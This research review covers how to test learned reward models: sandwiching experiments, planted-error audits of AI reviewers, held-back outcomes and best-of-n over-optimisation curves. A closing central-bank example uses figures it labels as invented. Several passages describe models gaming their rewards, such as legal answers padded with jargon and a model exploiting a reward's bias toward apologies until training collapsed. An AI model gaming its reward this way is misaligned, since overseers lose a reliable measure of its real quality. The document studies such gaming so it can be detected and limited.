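Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, expects training on more and more tasks to produce general skill. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of text, did not generalise well, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, did. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to programming to many other tasks.

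Patel objected that if models generalised, it would matter less whether a task could be verified. Amodei replied that developers already see substantial transfer from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, and that he was "almost sure" it would be enough. He had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him about generalisation, but adds that models often do worse on tasks they weren't trained on.

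Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will extend to hard-to-supervise tasks, because they attribute models' success at writing to reliable human feedback. *Writing-Zero* (2025) fits this explanation, since it improved creative writing with a reward model built for writing. But writing may be harder to supervise than they suggest, at least for automated judges. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard model judges, and even generated rubrics, undervalued expert human writing relative to fluent text by models.

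In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in both directions. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The conversation score is the percentage of replies that a judge model preferred to a standard set, adjusted for length.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
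|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions in many subjects, with answers checked by a model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Open-ended chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone greatly improved both programming and conversation, which Amodei's side can cite as support. But direct feedback on chat improved conversation about twice as much. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3.

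The chat-trained model also improved at mathematics almost as much as the one trained on mathematics. This suggests that some of the gains came from drawing out abilities the model already had, which many different rewards could do. Models that have already been trained extensively may gain less this way.

Transfer between similar tasks is easier to find. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a much more capable model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks and improved its scores on six outside programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was on a benchmark of only 20 tasks, where the model solved 5 instead of 1. Chandak and colleagues found broader transfer, with training on forecasts also improving calibration on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Calibrated probabilities are useful for planning, but a planner also has to come up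 with a good plan.

All these results come from tasks that somebody could score. They make it more plausible that some skill would carry over to designing a transit system, but they can't show how much. Amodei's prediction is about whether models will become good at such tasks, while Bowkis and colleagues also ask how anyone would know. Both could be right, because a model might learn to design excellent transit systems while its judges still couldn't tell its designs from persuasive bad ones.

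Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify relying on a training task. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when it will work. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a theory of this kind, along with tests on proxies not used in training. The other is to get better at scoring the true task, for example by splitting it up or holding debates. Scoring every training example this way may take too many resources, but developers could score a sample to check whether training on the easier task is working.

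## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Developers build learned rewards for tasks where the true outcome is missing, so they need other evidence to test the rewards against. Experts can answer some questions that other people can't judge, and their answers can be compared with the reward's scores. Testers can also plant mistakes in a report and check whether the reward penalizes them. Some real outcomes arrive later and can be compared with the earlier scores. Finally, flaws in a reward often become visible when a system is heavily optimized to score well on it. It makes sense to run the tests in this order, although developers have to set the real outcomes aside before training starts.

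### Borrowing answers from experts

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests a method of supervision on a task that experts can judge but the people using the method can't. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the people using the method and that of the experts. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Once they think they have succeeded, doctors assess the advice.

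In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and people had five minutes to answer each of these.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
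|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model closed roughly 40 percent of the gap between the model and the experts. But they saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. The researchers also left out one of the five participants in each group, who had beaten the model unaided. When the remaining four pooled their exam answers, 19 percent of their highest-confidence answers were wrong.

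In a later, less encouraging experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, was right 75 percent of the time, and people who had questioned it were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept its first answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped when the model was wrong, but didn't improve overall accuracy.

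Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that part of the original gain came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working when people have no knowledge the model lacks.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and a more realistic task, writing the requirements for a website. Its method replaces one vague request with many small choices, and the score is the share of the user's real requirements that the final document meets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.554 with this method and 0.359 after free conversation, a gain of 54 percent. But it scored 0.464 with no conversation at all, so the gain over that baseline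 is only 19 percent. Language models also simulated most of the users and did most of the scoring.

Completed research can also supply known answers for testing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that finished after a model's training data ended. A tester could give a reward model the plans that a laboratory considered at the start and check whether it gives the highest score to the plan that worked. Older models are useful for this because more projects have finished since their training data ended.

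If a reward passes, people without expert knowledge can use it to reach judgements close to the experts' on tasks of that kind. The test can't detect mistakes that the experts share, though completed projects can expose some of them. It is a warning sign if people using the method do no better than they would by accepting the model's answer, or if they grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

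### Planting errors

A tester can also plant errors in good work, so that the correct answers are known in advance. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different models missed different errors. Rerunning the same model found no new errors.

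All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reader would ask about its absence, but the remaining text contained nothing false. His first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so a near-perfect result may only mean that the test was too easy.

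In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 79.5 percent of the numerical errors but only 18.2 percent of the false claims about cited work. The researchers' own system, which is required to read the cited papers, found 46.7 percent of those claims. An average over all errors would have hidden GPT-5.5's weakness on false claims about cited work. Such a weakness matters in a reward because training can move a system's mistakes towards the kind the reward fails to penalise.

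Both studies tested reviewers that list errors. A reward also has to be lower when a document contains an error, so a tester should score each document with and without the planted error and count how often the damaged copy scores lower. Harmless edits of the same length are a useful control, since some rewards may fall after any change to a polished text.

False alarms need to be counted separately. Litvak didn't measure them, and his best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system undamaged copies, and found false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems. But undamaged papers have mistakes too. An AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper, although the checker can also be wrong. Comparing two copies of the same paper largely avoids this problem because both contain the original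 mistakes.

A reward fails this test if it lowers the score for some kind of error no more often than chance, or no more often than it does for harmless edits. Passing shows that the reward responds to the kinds of error the tester thought of, at the severities tried. Nobody knows how closely these resemble the errors in real work, or those that training will produce.

### Holding back real outcomes

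When some true outcomes will eventually be known, developers can keep a random sample of cases out of training. They save a dated copy of the reward model and its score for each case, then compare those scores with the outcomes as they come in. They need the dated copy because a reward model updated in the meantime may already have learned from news of the outcomes.

The sample should include low-scoring cases. Suppose a research council scores 200 proposals, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the projects' value ten years later. If the council funds only the top half, the correlation among funded projects will be about 0.33 (assuming normal distributions), so the reward will look worse than it is. The council also won't find out whether it was right to reject the others. Funding a few low-scoring proposals at random would solve both problems.

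A correlation estimated from a small sample is very imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 outcomes, and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200.

The sample should also include actions that the trained system chose, since a measure can stop predicting outcomes once people act on it, as happened with the drugs for irregular heartbeats. If scores predict outcomes for both old and new choices, the reward has worked so far, under current conditions and with the current amount of training. If each new group of high-scoring choices turns out worse than the last, the reward is failing. Developers who use these outcomes to correct the reward need a fresh sample for the next test.

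### Raising the pressure until the true score falls

A reward that ranks ordinary outputs well may still fail on the unusual outputs that training can produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that don't. Their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when another model is trained against them. A further test is therefore to optimise against the reward in stages and measure quality independently of the reward at each stage.

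Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this at OpenAI in 2022. They treated a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it, which let them measure the "true" score at any level of pressure. One way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

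where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further pressure counteracts the gain. Both have to come from measurements. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4 and n is about 147.

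| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers gives 90 percent of the largest possible gain, so stopping well before the peak loses little. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), and used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A safe limit for best-of-n therefore can't be reused for reinforcement learning.

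A gap between the proxy and the true score doesn't prove over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for the proxy then raises the true score only half as much as the proxy, but the true score keeps rising. If the true score falls, the reward has a worse kind of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which always exceeds the true score by the same amount ranks every output correctly, so selecting for it never causes a fall. The paper also lists other patterns in the true score, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement.

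More recent experiments still find that test scores eventually fall during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2 percent. Its test score then fell while the training reward kept rising to 72 percent. A similar model trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Accuracy can also fall almost as soon as training starts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so even a limit on it that seemed strict would not have prevented the drop. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test had fallen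 by 43 points.

More data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a model, this one with 70 billion parameters, as the truth. The largest true gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41 percent. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M. They measured the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it.

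If the independent score keeps rising, the reward is usable with that optimisation method, up to the optimisation pressure tested. The result doesn't extend to longer training, and it is weak evidence if the independent judge has the same blind spots as the reward. The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while the independent score stays flat or falls. Another is a feature that becomes increasingly common in high-scoring outputs. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the model being trained exploited this until training collapsed.

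### Reviewing a reward for a central bank's adviser

Suppose a central bank wants to train a model to write a memo before each of its eight meetings a year. Each memo recommends an interest rate and forecasts inflation. The proposed reward comes from a reward model trained on economists' marks for 5,000 memos. The true outcome is stable inflation over the next few years without needless unemployment. All the results below are invented.

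A bank tests its reward model on 400 pairs of memos, after specialists in monetary policy have chosen the better memo in each pair. The model passes, agreeing with the specialists on 80 percent of pairs, compared with 70 percent for an untrained language model and 85 percent for a second group of specialists. But in 2021 many central bankers wrongly expected a rise in inflation to be temporary. To check for this mistake, the bank trains a second version using only text and marks from before 2021 and tests it on 30 pairs of memos from that year. In 22 pairs, this version gives the higher score to the memo that calls the rise temporary, so it has learned the specialists' mistakes along with their knowledge.

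**Planted errors.** The bank damages 240 memos in four ways.

| Planted error | Damaged memo scored lower |
|---|---|
| A wrong figure | 57 of 60 |
| An effect in the wrong direction | 52 of 60 |
| A misquoted study | 48 of 60 |
| A missing risk | 33 of 60 |

The reward marks down only 33 of the 60 memos with deleted risks, which is no better than chance, even though its overall rate is 79 percent. The bank adds a check that each memo covers a standard list of risks, then tests the reward again by deleting different risks from new memos. The reward now marks down 47 out of 60, but it is still weak on risks that aren't on the list.

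**Held-back outcomes.** The bank compares the memos' inflation forecasts with what happens a year later. Three years provide 24 forecasts but only three separate one-year periods. If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.3 across countries, adding forecasts for 20 other countries would provide only about as much information as adding three countries with independent errors. This test could reveal a bad reward within a few years, but it can't establish a good one that soon. It also tests only the forecasts, not the recommended interest rates.

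To test the reward model under selection pressure, the adviser writes up to 256 drafts for each of 100 past meetings, and the reward model selects one. Specialists mark the selected memos without knowing how many drafts each was chosen from.

| Drafts to choose from | Reward | Specialists' mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 68 | 64 |
| 16 | 73 | 66 |
| 64 | 77 | 65 |
| 256 | 80 | 61 |

The specialists' marks level off at around 16 drafts and then fall. The recommendations in the memos selected from 256 drafts have so many conditions that no result could prove them wrong. The bank decides to use the reward to choose among at most 16 drafts and postpones reinforcement learning until it can pay specialists to mark memos throughout training.

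Before that training begins, the bank should write down what it will do if the results are bad, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. I suggest three rules.

1. Stop when the specialists' marks fall at two checks in a row while the reward rises, and return to the version with the best marks.
2. Refresh the reward when it no longer detects some kind of planted error, when high-scoring memos share a new trick, or when the bank changes its policy framework. This means collecting marks on the adviser's latest memos, retraining the reward model and repeating the tests with new material. The survey of reward hacking reports that such retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time, so if a refresh doesn't let the bank apply more pressure safely, it should change the design of the reward.
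3. Keep the system advisory until enough held-back outcomes exist to show that its recommendations are better than the committee's own. With one economy and eight meetings a year, that could take longer than anyone's career, so the committee should expect to go on setting interest rates itself.
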